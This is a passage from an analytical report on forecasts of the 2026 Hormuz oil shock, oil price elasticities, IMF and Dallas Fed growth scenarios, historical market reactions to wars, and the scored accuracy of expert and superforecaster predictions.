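|---|---|---|
| 5% | $93 | $99 |
| 10% | $117 | $141 |
| 15% | $140 | $207 |
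| 20% | $163 | $310 |

A $200 forecast was therefore not absurd. A 15% supply loss produces that price at the elasticity Brooks used, as does a 10% loss at an elasticity of 0.1, roughly the elasticity that the World Bank's 2023 scenarios implied.

Brooks argues that the events of 2026 confirmed the academic estimates of elasticity, but the price of oil cannot confirm them without a separate measure of the supply loss. By linear approximation, a 60% price rise is consistent with either a 9% loss and an elasticity of 0.15 or a 6% loss and an elasticity of 0.1.

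The oil analyst Rory Johnston, who predicted $200 oil in March, explains his forecast in ChinaTalk's *China and the Iran War Oil Shock That Wasn't*. He expected that even with pipelines and emergency reserves, consumers would have to do without 5 to 7 mb/d. He thought a price of $120 to $130 would reduce demand by only 1 or 2 mb/d, so the price would have to go much higher. That estimate implies a demand elasticity of about 0.03, close to the one behind JPMorgan's $380 scenario for Russian oil. Johnston attributes his error to not foreseeing what China would do, but the very low elasticity probably contributed.

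### What replaced the lost oil

The net loss was much smaller than the gross loss because other oil replaced much of the lost supply. Brooks and Ben Harris listed the replacements in *The timing of the impending crude crisis* (Brookings, 22 May 2026). They counted only crude, of which the strait had carried 15 mb/d.

Some of the replacement supply could continue indefinitely. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could send an extra 5.7 mb/d through pipelines to ports outside the strait, and the world had been producing 0.7 mb/d more than it used. The rest would run out, because governments were releasing about 2.5 mb/d from emergency stocks and Asian buyers were using up Russian and Iranian oil that had been waiting in tankers at sea. Adding up the estimates gives the remaining gap in each period.

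| Period in 2026 | Crude no longer passing, mb/d | Pipelines and earlier surplus | Emergency stocks | Russian and Iranian oil at sea | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | 12.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Late April | 13.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| May | 13.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| June | 13.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.6 |
| From mid-July | 13.5 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |

Physical oil prices reached their spring peak when this gap was smallest. One likely reason is that emergency oil takes weeks to reach refineries, and pipelines that end on the Red Sea are of little help to Asian buyers if ships cannot safely sail south. Traders were also pricing in the larger gap to come.

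Brooks and Harris warned that oil could reach $120 if the strait stayed shut beyond June, and nearly $150 once traders expected the temporary supplies to run out. Those prices fit the linear approximation with an elasticity of 0.15 if one measures the gap as a share of the 45 mb/d of crude traded internationally. As a share of the 100 mb/d the world uses, the July gap is about 7%, which gives $103 to $114.

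Brent cost $86 a barrel in mid-July, according to MarineLink's *Oil Surges to Four-Week High as US-Iran Trade Blows* (2026), so even the lower range was too high at first. But the forecast assumed the strait would stay almost completely shut, whereas the interim deal of 17 June had let more oil out. In *Five lessons from the oil market shock*, Cahill (2026) described a notable increase in exports before fighting resumed in July. After tanker attacks multiplied, physical Brent averaged $114 in September, according to the marine fuel publication Ship & Bunker.

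Brooks's two pieces are not easy to reconcile. In May he warned that prices would jump when stocks ran low, but in June he rejected the objection that the $125 ceiling would fail because stocks were being run down. The June piece puts more weight on how well buyers adapted. South Korea, for example, lost most of its Saudi oil in April but bought so much from Canada and elsewhere that its total imports barely fell. Brooks acknowledges that this spread the shortage around the world without reducing it.

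### China's missing imports

The largest surprise is missing from the list of replacements: China cut its seaborne crude imports by more than 5 mb/d, or over 40%, according to *Crude Calculations* (Vaitheeswaran, 2026), an August article from the Council on Foreign Relations. That was enough to cover the whole gap Brooks and Harris had projected for June. Some of this cut may overlap with the earlier surplus, since China had been buying oil to store.

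Vaitheeswaran and Johnston disagree about what the cut shows. Vaitheeswaran argues that lower demand was the main cushion, citing Chinese policies that promoted electric vehicles, public transport and energy saving, while acknowledging that China also used its reserves. Johnston thinks hidden stocks explain most of the cut. Chinese refineries processed about 3 mb/d less oil, but traffic and flights hardly changed. Satellite images showed visible storage tanks still fuller than on 1 March, so China probably drew on underground caverns and on stocks of petrol and diesel that outsiders cannot see.

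Chinese pump prices support Johnston's explanation. The government let them rise by only 30%. With an elasticity of 0.15, that would cut consumption by about 4%, or less than 1 mb/d in a country that uses about 16. Higher pump prices therefore cannot account for a cut of 5 mb/d.

If most of the missing imports came out of storage, 2026 was a weaker test of Brooks's elasticity than it seems, because consumers never had to do without that much oil. The calm price also depended on China's decision to buy less oil, which hardly anyone had predicted. Johnston estimates that China bought about 450 million barrels less than usual up to June, more than the emergency release that the IEA's members had agreed. China could have kept buying, and Johnston had expected it to use its reserves only to protect itself.

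### The Dallas Fed's model

On 20 March, Kilian, Plante and Richter's *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means* estimated the cost of closures lasting one, two and three quarters. Kilian had earlier argued that monetary policy explained much of the stagflation of the 1970s, so he was unlikely to exaggerate the harm done by oil shocks. But a complete closure would remove nearly 20% of world oil supply, compared with about 6% in each of the 1973 and 1990 shocks.

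In their model, traders know that a war can suddenly cut oil supply, and the probability of this changes over time. When the probability rises, traders store oil, which pushes up the price and slows the economy even if the war never comes. Once supply is cut, they run down their stocks at a rate that depends on how long they expect the cut to last. Traders who expect a closure of three quarters, for example, see a 58% chance that the strait will still be shut in the next quarter and a 35% chance in the quarter after that.

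| Complete closure from the second quarter | WTI in the second, third and fourth quarters | Effect on annualised world growth in those quarters, in percentage points | Effect on output by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $98, $68, $67 | −2.9, +2.2, +0.1 | −0.2% |
| Two quarters | $98, $115, $76 | −2.9, −1.2, +2.7 | −0.3% |
| Three quarters | $98, $115, $132 | −2.9, −1.2, −1.1 | −1.3% |

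An annualised rate is what a quarter's change would amount to if it continued for a year, so a drop of 2.9 points leaves output about 0.7% lower at the end of the quarter. Averaged over all of 2026, the three cases reduce growth by about 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 points. In the model, a 20% loss of supply raises the price from $60 to only $98 because stocks cover part of the shortage.

The first forecast price was about right, since Brent averaged about $103 in May and WTI usually costs a few dollars less. WTI then cost $80 in mid-July, $96 on 9 September and $101 on 23 October, well above the $67 or $68 forecast for a one-quarter closure and well below the $132 forecast for the longest closure.

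A later version allowed for pipelines by assuming a 15% loss of supply. *Implications of the Iran war for U.S. inflation*, by Kilian, Plante and colleagues, found that with that loss, a three-quarter closure would raise WTI to a peak of $115 in October. The actual price was about a tenth lower.

The growth forecast was also fairly accurate after adjusting for the oil actually lost. Losing 3.6 months of exports over nine months averages about 8% of world supply. The March article estimated that a 10% loss would reduce growth by 1.6 points in the first quarter of the closure instead of 2.9. Scaling down its estimate for a closure lasting three quarters in the same proportion gives a loss of about 0.4 points for 2026. The IMF's October growth forecast was 0.3 points below its peacetime estimate.

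The sharp second-quarter drop in the model is harder to confirm. China, the largest oil importer, reported steady growth between the first and second quarters, although its oil stocks may have protected it from the shortage.

### The growth scenarios

The IMF's April scenarios are easier to check because they specified an oil price as well as a growth rate. The reference forecast and the two scenarios come from the IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), and the October figures come from ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

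| IMF forecast for 2026 | Average oil price | World growth | World inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, reference | $82 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| April, adverse scenario | about $100 | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| April, severe scenario | about $110 | about 2% | 5.8% |
| October | $96 | 3.1% | 4.7% |

By October the expected oil price was close to that in the adverse scenario, but expected growth was 0.6 points higher. The main reason is probably that oil was only part of the scenario. The IMF also assumed that companies would pay higher interest rates relative to governments, and that households and businesses would expect more inflation, leading central banks to raise rates. In the severe scenario these reactions accounted for 0.7 of the 1.3 points of lost growth, and energy prices for 0.6.

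Investors did not panic, as the scenarios had assumed they would. World shares reached record highs by June, and the S&P 500 fell only 0.5% on 23 October, when Brent traded above $117 for the first time since April, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Crude Gains More Than 10% in October, Settles at $116.72* (2026).

In May, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie published gloomier scenarios, which Schuler (2026) describes in *Hormuz Closure Could Send Oil to $200 and Trigger Global Recession*. If the strait reopened by June, Brent would fall to about $80 by the end of the year. If it stayed largely shut until September, the world would have a shallow recession in the second half of 2026. If it stayed largely shut all year, Brent would approach $200 and world output would shrink by up to 0.4%.

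The third scenario came closest to what happened to shipping, but its economic forecasts were far too pessimistic. The second came closest on oil volumes, since most Gulf crude was flowing again by September. Even so, in October the IMF expected no recession. Wood Mackenzie's worst case had the European Union's output falling by 1.5%, whereas the IMF expected the euro area to grow by 1.1%.

### How much AI investment hid

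The IMF attributes much of the resilience to the AI boom, which it said in October was offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas. Its upgrades went mainly to countries that build AI platforms or supply the hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The 3.1% figure therefore understates what the war cost.

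AI is unlikely to explain the whole difference from the adverse scenario, though. Closing a gap of 0.6 points would take about $700 billion of extra output in a single year. Much of the AI boom was already in the April forecasts, so the extra output would have had to come on top of that.

Inflation is a useful check because a boom in AI investment would not lower it much in the same year and might raise it. The adverse scenario added 1.5 points to world inflation. The October estimate was only about 0.8 points above the same baseline, so the IMF had overestimated the effect on inflation by about 0.7 points.

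The euro area is another check, since it imports most of its oil and has had a smaller AI boom than the United States. The IMF lowered its forecast for euro area growth in 2026 from 1.3% in January to 1.1% in October. The adverse scenario implied a loss of 0.6 points for advanced economies as a group, including the less exposed United States.

These comparisons suggest that the war reduced world economic growth in 2026 by roughly half a percentage point, and that AI investment offset perhaps 0.2 points of that. The adverse scenario would then have been too pessimistic, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

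### The comparison with 1980

Many warnings in 2026 drew on memories of the 1970s. The American economy has changed a great deal since then. In *U.S. economy less vulnerable to geopolitical oil price shocks*, Kilian, Plante and Richter modeled the loss of 15% of world oil supply for one quarter, using the American economy as it was in 1980 and as it was in 2024, to estimate how much difference those changes make.

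| American economy in the model | Fall in annualised growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As in 1980 | 5.6 |
| As in 2024 | 0.3 |
| As in 2024, but spending as large a share on oil as in 1980 | 0.7 |
| As in 2024, but with the oil trade balance of 1980 | 1.3 |
| As in 2024, but with both | 5.1 |

Spending on oil fell from nearly 8% of American output in 1980 to 3% in 2024, and the United States went from importing a lot of oil to exporting slightly more than it imports. Each change alone accounts for little of the difference, but together they account for nearly all of it. A jump in the oil price hurts an economy that spends heavily on oil, but if the economy also exports oil, the extra income makes up for much of the loss. In 1980 the United States spent heavily on oil and didn't have that export income.

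The figure of 5.6 points is an extrapolation, because the war between Iran and Iraq that began in 1980 removed only about 4% of world supply. In the model, a loss of that size reduces American growth by 1.5 points. Americans still bear a cost in 2026. In the version of the model with a 15% loss, the closure adds 0.6 to 1.1 points to their inflation over the year, depending on whether it lasts one quarter or three.

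The same 15% loss reduces growth in the rest of the world by 1.7 points, about six times as much as in the United States. In 1980 the two effects would have been similar.

### Who paid

World growth is weighted by the size of each economy, so small, poor importers barely affect it. In October the IMF expected growth in emerging and developing economies to slow from 4.5% in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026. In April it had forecast 3.9%, and 4.2% without the war. It also expected the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to shrink, after forecasting 1.9% growth in April. Just 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April.

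Vaitheeswaran writes that the war weakened Bangladesh's trade and public finances, and that fuel prices in Nigeria reportedly rose by nearly 50%, even though Nigeria exports oil. When South Korea outbid others for Canadian crude, the shortage moved to countries that could not afford to do the same. The forecasts of a global recession were wrong, but the April forecasts for many of these countries were too optimistic.

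### Errors in both directions

Neither the alarming nor the reassuring forecasts were consistently right. In mid-April, with Brent at about $95, the Atlantic Council's *The Strait of Hormuz closure forces a choice* warned that the worst might still lie ahead, and futures peaked two weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that in late May the head of Chevron expected more upward pressure on prices in June and July, and UBS thought that buffers were largely exhausted. Prices fell in June after the two governments signed their interim deal.

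A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, forecast in June that the European Union and Asia would be running out of oil by the end of the summer. It calculated how fast reserves were shrinking and assumed that rate would continue, but exports recovered and buyers cut back as prices rose.

The fall in prices in June misled some forecasters the other way. In a July presentation, EPRINC (2026), an American energy research group, said the market had turned from scarcity to surplus and expected oversupply to build by the fourth quarter, though it added that prices could return to $90 to $100 if the deal broke down. It did, and Brent closed at $118 on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *December Brent Posts Highest Close Since April Amid Oman Tanker Attack* (2026). On 14 July an analyst at the bank ANZ thought the escalation had peaked and expected oil to stay between $85 and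 $90, but by 9 September it was above $100.

Brent also fell back from its October peak, ending November at about $96 and recording its first monthly loss since June, as Gulf producers kept exporting despite the attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026). Forecasters who predicted in October that high prices would persist may therefore also have been too pessimistic.

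### What is left of the buffers

The world entered the war with oil stocks of 8.2 billion barrels, about a five-year high. By June governments had drawn 440 million barrels from their reserves, and the American reserve was down to a third of its capacity, according to S&P Global (2026). In July the EIA projected that stocks in rich countries would fall below 2.3 billion barrels by December, the lowest since 2003.

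The Tony Blair Institute's *Beyond Hormuz* argues that the economic fallout has been smaller than expected, but that countries have less protection in the second closure, which followed the collapse of the June truce, than they had in the first. This matters for any forecast based on the first nine months. If China resumed its usual purchases while the strait was still disrupted, importers would have to replace 5 mb/d more than they did in the spring, and few countries could release reserves on the same scale again.

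The IMF's October forecast for 2027 assumes that oil and gas shipments through the strait will resume by March. Its two earlier assumptions about the reopening proved too optimistic. The American government also helped keep prices down by lending companies oil from its reserve. They must return it between November 2026 and 2028, with premiums of up to 25%, which will add to demand just as other countries try to refill their own reserves.

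## What hundreds of conflicts show about market reactions

Famous wars are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that frightened investors. Some economists have instead studied every conflict they could date, including many that few investors noticed. Most of these conflicts had no detectable effect on share prices in rich countries when they began. When a war did affect these prices, they often rose. The largest losses were in the countries where the fighting took place.

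### A hundred outbreaks

In *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict* (2005), Guidolin and La Ferrara ran a separate event study on each of 112 conflicts that began between 1974 and 2004, 84 of them internal conflicts such as civil wars. Using weekly data, they compared the week of each outbreak with a baseline of the preceding 100 weeks. They repeated the exercise with a revised list of 101 conflicts in the published version (2010).

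| Asset (2010 version) | Conflicts followed by a significant fall | Conflicts followed by a significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| American shares | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| British shares | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| French shares | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Japanese shares | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Oil futures, all conflicts | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Oil futures, Middle East conflicts | 45.5% | 27.3% |

At the 5% significance level, about one conflict in twenty would appear to move an asset by chance. American shares reacted to about four in twenty, so some outbreaks clearly mattered to investors, but most did not.

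Guidolin and La Ferrara also conclude that American shares tend to rise when a war starts. The evidence is thin, because they found 12 rises and 8 falls, and a fair coin would land heads 12 or more times in 20 tosses a quarter of the time. They also measured American shares against a world index, so a positive abnormal return can mean that American shares fell less than others. In the 2005 version, the world index fell significantly in 11.2% of conflicts and rose significantly in 6.7%.

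The average effect depends on how it is calculated. A 2005 regression on the whole sample found that a conflict typically moved share returns by less than 0.2%, which was not significant. The 2010 version reports a significant rise of 1.4 percentage points in American shares, but it also subtracts about 0.2 points for every thousand kilometres between the conflict and America. The 1.4 points therefore apply only to a war at almost no distance from the United States. The estimated effect falls to zero at about 7,000 kilometres, and Kyiv and Baghdad are both farther than that from New York.

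The result for oil is much stronger. Only 11 of the conflicts were in the Middle East, but oil futures reacted significantly to eight of them, falling in five cases and rising in three. Guidolin and La Ferrara think that buyers hoard oil while a war threatens and stop when it begins, which fits the fall in oil prices in January 1991.

The political scientists Gerald Schneider and Vera Troeger studied how the severity of events in three conflicts of the 1990s affected American, British and French shares. According to Guidolin and La Ferrara's summary of the study, severe escalation in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and the wars in the former Yugoslavia lowered share prices. But American shares rose when the confrontation with Iraq intensified, apparently because investors took it as a sign of Western resolve.

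### What a one-week window misses

Investors had probably seen many of these conflicts coming, so a study of the first week would miss some of the effect. Guidolin and La Ferrara tried windows of up to nine weeks and got similar results, though longer windows are noisier.

*What two conflicts reveal about investor expectations in the global arms industry* (2026), an article from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, reports that shares in large arms companies earned abnormal returns of about 10% in the week after Russia invaded Ukraine but did not react significantly to the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. The researchers attribute the difference to government policy, since Germany announced a €100 billion military fund within days of the invasion. A one-week window cannot separate the effect of the invasion from the effect of the fund.

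The same problem affects the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Guidolin and La Ferrara found that world shares had a cumulative abnormal return of about 10% over the five weeks to the end of the invasion week, and inferred that investors saw the start of the war as good news. That rise is compatible with the 2003 study of contracts on Saddam Hussein, which measured fear before the outbreak.

### The war puzzle

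In *The war puzzle*, Brune, Hens and colleagues (2014) compared the two phases directly, using the wars that had cost the United States the most since 1939. To track the likelihood of each war, they counted the *New York Times* articles that mentioned both "war" and the country concerned. In 2002 and 2003 this count had a correlation of 0.66 with the odds of an invasion published by the journalist William Saletan, so it was a reasonable substitute for wars without published odds.

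Before the Second World War, the escalation in Vietnam, the Gulf War and the Iraq War, American shares tended to fall as the number of articles rose, but they rose around the start of each war. They also rose around the start of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. Shares fell after three surprise attacks. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 3% in a day after Pearl Harbor, and shares fell by nearly 5% after North Korea invaded the South and by about 5.7% in a week after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

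Shares fell after surprise attacks because investors had to price in the whole expected loss at once. It is harder to explain why shares rise when a war that investors already thought likely becomes certain.

The pattern rests on only eight outbreaks, and the method makes a rise easy to find. Brune and colleagues tried many dates around each outbreak and chose the one at which a single jump best fit the share index. If the index drifts upwards for any reason, this method will usually find an upward jump. For the Gulf War, the best-fitting date was 4 February 1991, 18 days after the bombing began. For the Second World War, it was 5 September 1939, four days after Germany invaded Poland. They attribute this delay to slow news, but a better explanation is that 5 September was the first trading day after Britain and France declared war. The Dow rose about 7% that day, so at least this rally was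 not an artefact of the method.

### What could explain the rally

One explanation for shares rising when war breaks out is relief that the uncertainty is over. Brune and colleagues show that this could happen if investors value a gamble at its average return minus some multiple of its variance. Suppose that a war would cut share prices by 15% and investors think it 90% likely. The outbreak removes the last 10% chance of peace, which should lower prices by 1.5%. It also removes a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.15², or about 0.002. The multiple would have to be above 7 for shares to rise at all, and about 67 for them to rise 12%, as they did in March 2003. Economists usually assume a figure below 5. An investor with a multiple above 7 would also prefer a certain war to a 10% chance of peace, which is hard to believe.

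Another possible explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. Brune and colleagues reject it because even a very pessimistic investor should not value an unclear situation below its worst possible outcome, which they take to be war. But wars differ in severity, so if investors fear a long war or a chemical attack, shares can be worth less before the outbreak than after a mild start.

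As with the rally of 2003, the simpler explanation is that investors were learning how severe the war would be. Brune and colleagues object that nobody expected a short war in 1939, but the United States was neutral then and American companies could expect large orders from Europe. They also ask why investors did not welcome the rising chance of war earlier, since it brought the end of the war closer. But investors usually learn little about how mild a war will be from news that it has become more likely.

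Two later wars fit the view that investors react to a war's severity. If relief from uncertainty were enough to lift shares, they should rise after any war that investors saw coming. But Russian and European shares fell sharply on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, despite almost four months of warnings, because the attack was larger than many investors had expected. World shares also fell in March 2026, after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz.

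Overreaction is harder to rule out. An old saying, often attributed to the banker Nathan Rothschild, is to buy "on the sound of the cannon", the idea being that frightened investors sell too cheaply. If they do, buying during a crisis should also be profitable when the crisis ends peacefully. Brune and colleagues studied only crises that became wars, so they could not test this.

### Whether bond yields foresee wars

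In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Chadefaux (2017) used government bond yields to estimate the risk investors saw before all wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. He found that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war.

Falling bond prices at the outbreak of war don't by themselves show that investors underestimated the risk. Suppose investors correctly give each of 100 crises a 20% chance of war, and 20 of them become wars. Bond prices fall in those 20 cases and rise in the other 80 as the danger passes. A study of wars leaves out those 80 cases, so investors appear to have been too calm. To show that investors underestimate risk, a researcher would have to check whether war follows more than 20% of the crises to which investors give a 20% chance.

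In *Pricing Conflict Risk*, Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera found that, over the past two decades, government bond prices fell by an average of 0.7 points after a conflict involving a state broke out. In 2023 slides for the same project, Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño conclude that such swings do not imply that investors misprice conflict risk.

*Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) shows that yields on Nordic government bonds implied a significantly higher risk of war around the major events that led up to the Second World War. Bond investors noticed the danger, although historians had long held that few people in the Nordic countries saw the war coming.

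### The geopolitical risk index

The Federal Reserve economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello built a geopolitical risk index that tracks the share of newspaper articles discussing war, terrorism and military tension, and separates threats from attacks. They found that a rise in the index tends to precede lower investment and employment, and that both threats and attacks do harm. Attacks can therefore hurt the economy over the following months even if share prices rise on the first day.

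The index measures press attention, which can differ from danger. Ortiz, Rodrigo and Saborido (2026) note in *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Sovereign Risk* that it uses ten English-language newspapers, so a country scores highly when the foreign press notices it. They cite research in which bad geopolitical news in Russian newspapers predicted harm to Russia's economy, while similar news in English-language papers did not.

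Ortiz and colleagues built indicators from local media in 42 countries for 2018 to 2025 to explain the cost of insuring government debt against default. Geopolitical shocks raised this cost for exposed countries, but investors also moved into safe assets and global borrowing costs fell, which offset part of the rise. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the direct effect was smaller in countries farther from the war, as was the effect on share prices. Distance explained about 35% of the variation between countries.

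### What wars cost

Share prices give little information about the size of the damage, so *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) measures it from national statistics. The data cover 60 economies from 1870 to 2023 and include 694 cases of a war starting on a country's territory. The paper measures a war's intensity by its casualties, including wounded and captured soldiers, as a share of the local pre-war population. The table gives its estimates for a war with casualties of 2% of that population.

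| Type of country | Output | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Country where the war takes place | falls almost 10% within about four years | 20% below trend after six years |
| Country fighting abroad | no clear change | hold up best |
| Bystander that imported goods worth 3% of its GDP from the war site | falls 2% | fall |
| Bystander with no such trade | little change | little change |

Output at the war site took about 12 years to return to its previous trend, although the average war lasted only three. Consumer prices there rose about 20% above trend.

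A "war of average intensity" is far worse than a typical war. Average casualties were 1.65% of the population, but the median was only 0.15%, because a few very deadly wars raise the average. Federle and colleagues found that the damage grows roughly in proportion to casualties, so the median war would reduce output by less than 1%. The headline figure also depends on which wars are in the sample. In an early version of the paper, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2024) estimated a 30% loss for large wars between states, and in a September 2024 version they estimated 20% for wars between states. The final version includes civil wars.

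Share prices at the war site barely reacted at first, which Federle and colleagues take to mean that investors did not fully anticipate the damage. But their measure of a war's intensity counts casualties over the whole war, which nobody could know at the outbreak. Prices may therefore have fallen slowly because investors were learning how severe the war was, rather than because they had misjudged what a war of known severity would do.

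### Whether shares recover within months

Financial commentators often say that shares soon recover from wars. The blog post *Geopolitical Shocks and Stocks* cites a JPMorgan study of 36 events, from Germany's invasion of France to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. American shares performed no differently in the six months afterwards than in any random six months. Only the oil crisis of the 1970s had a lasting effect.

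This evidence is weaker than it looks. American share returns over six months have a standard deviation of about 11%, so the average of 36 events has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. A study of this size would usually fail to detect an average loss of 3%. Measuring returns from the day of the event also leaves out any fall as war approached. And investors lost heavily in the exception, since the S&P 500 did not regain its January 1973 level until 1980, by which time consumer prices had almost doubled.

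The larger problem is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived. The United States has a long, unbroken record of share prices partly because no war has destroyed its exchange. Federle and colleagues never count it as a war site, because they exclude attacks on remote islands such as Hawaii. Its share prices therefore show how a rich country fares when it fights abroad or stays out.

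The St Petersburg stock exchange closed in 1914, reopened briefly in 1917 and then closed for good, and the Bolsheviks confiscated the companies whose shares it had traded. Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share indexes for 39 countries to correct for the bias of studying only markets that survived. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. War explains only part of that gap.

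Studies of war sites have a similar gap. Brune and colleagues could not examine most of the countries where the wars they studied took place, because exchanges did not exist, governments controlled them or data were missing. If the worst-hit exchanges are also missing from Federle and colleagues' data, the 20% loss at war sites is an underestimate.

### The peso problem

Even a complete record can mislead if it doesn't include a rare disaster that investors had good reason to fear. Economists call this the peso problem. Mexico held its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar from 1954, yet for years investors demanded extra interest to hold pesos. They seemed to be mistaken until August 1976, when the government let the peso fall and it lost more than a third of its value.

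Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a war that halves share prices. Investors should then demand an extra return of about one percentage point a year. Over 30 years there is a 55% chance that no such war happens, and a historian would wrongly conclude that they had been too cautious. In the other 45% of cases, the same investors may wrongly seem complacent.

The Iraq War is a possible example. Option prices in early 2003 implied a 10% chance that war would cut American share prices by more than 30%. If that was a fair estimate, there was a 90% chance that investors would avoid such a fall, and shares would probably rally if they did. Brune and colleagues doubt this explanation because shares rose at the start of the war, when Saddam Hussein could still have used any chemical weapons he had. But prices could rise once the danger shrank, even if it had not disappeared.

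A single disaster can also change how likely investors think another one is. In *Pricing Catastrophe*, Ichev and Spruk (2026) estimated what Israel's borrowing costs would have been without the attack of 7 October 2023, based on other advanced economies. Yields on Israel's ten-year bonds rose well above this estimate and stayed there. Ichev and Spruk attribute the gap mainly to greater fear of rare disasters. The war that followed lasted far longer than Israel's previous wars in Gaza and added to the government's debt, so some of the higher yields probably reflect costs Israel had already incurred.

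## The scored records of superforecasters, experts and economists

Studies of past wars show how investors reacted as a group, but governments and companies also ask individuals what will happen. Researchers have scored such forecasts since the 1980s. Practised forecasters are good at predicting whether an event will happen within a few months, while economists are bad at predicting recessions. Few of the scored questions are about how much damage a war or a blocked strait would do.

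### Experts and simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large study, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. It drew on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts on subjects such as the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Most predictions were for one, three or five years ahead. Tetlock compared specialists with experts from other fields and with simple rules. One rule, base-rate extrapolation, assumes that events will keep happening as often as before. If a region's governments have lost power in one year out of five, the rule gives a 20% chance of a government losing power next year.

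The experts were overconfident. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, or the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Experts who could tolerate uncertainty did better than those who wanted firm answers.

Reviewers often summarised Tetlock's book as showing that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects that reading. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the research consultancy Arb (2022), points out that the specialists were compared with people who had doctorates in other subjects, and that experts did far better than undergraduates. Tetlock had also promised the experts anonymity, so they had little reason to try hard.

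The 2023 paper scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 on some questions that nobody could settle until 2022. Forecasters had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede.

| Subject | Brier score of specialists | Brier score of other forecasters | Score for always stating the overall frequency |
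|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups' forecasts were more accurate than predicting the overall frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists did better than others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also declined about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves evidence that a specialist can follow. Borders often change because of wars, so the result is discouraging for forecasts of wars decades ahead. It is tentative, however, because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers.

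Long-range forecasters also have to add up risk correctly over time. If a strait has a 3% chance of closing each year and the years are independent, the chance that it closes at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. Tetlock and his co-authors cite research showing that people usually underestimate how fast such risks accumulate.

### The intelligence agencies' tournament

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid five teams to compete at forecasting world events. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), more than 25,000 people made well over a million predictions. The questions covered topics such as the price of Brent crude, clashes between China and Japan, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. IARPA compared the teams' Brier scores, averaged over every day that a question was open.

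The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. At the end of each year it named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams of about twelve. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions. If they had only been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average the next year. This is strong evidence of skill, but we can't tell from their record how well they would have done without the flattering title and able teammates the project gave them.

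Tetlock and Mellers's 2014 paper attributes about 10% of the project's advantage over the other teams to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. Training in probability improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams or on prediction markets by another 10%. The largest gain, about 35%, came from the formula for combining the forecasts.

The formula converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and takes their geometric mean, *o*. The combined forecast is

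*P* = *o*ᵃ ÷ (1 + *o*ᵃ)

The project estimated the exponent *a* from past questions. Suppose three people say 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and the geometric mean is 2.41. The combined forecast is 71% with *a* = 1 and 85% with *a* = 2. An exponent above 1 makes sense if each person knows something the others don't, because someone who knew all of it would be more confident than any of them. The project also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

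The same adjustment makes forecasts less accurate when forecasters share a mistake. In the first days of the invasion of Ukraine, Metaculus gave a 69% chance that Kyiv would fall by April. An exponent of 2 would have raised that to 83% and worsened its Brier score from 0.48 to 0.69. At the start of a war, most outsiders read the same news and make the same assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

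The project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86% of days. That figure overstates their skill, because it includes the final days of questions whose answers were nearly certain, and because betting against change is often right. The combined forecasts were also 60% more accurate than the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone, which is a more useful measure.

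### The claim of a 30% edge

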